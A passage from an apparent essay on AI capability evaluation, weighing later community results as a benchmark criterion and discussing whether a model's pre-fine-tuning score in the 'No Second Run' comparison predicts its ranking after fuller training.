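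The other possible criterion is what people later achieve with the same model. A tester could publish trained scores now and compare them a year later with the best results anyone has reached using better prompts, tools or training. This would not require hiding abilities artificially, and the later methods would differ from the tester's own. But the best later result is still only a lower limit on what the model can do, and popular models would have an advantage because more people work on them.

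*No Second Run* sets up a small test of this kind, though perhaps not by design. It reports that scores before fine-tuning don't preserve the ranking after it. Yet in its own comparison with three other base models, 801-30B-A3B came second on default scores and stayed second after all four had the same fine-tuning. That fine-tuning was light, and a fully trained version with much more training is planned for release. If that version does about as well against its fully trained rivals as the score after light fine-tuning implied, that score will have predicted a result that was not yet known.
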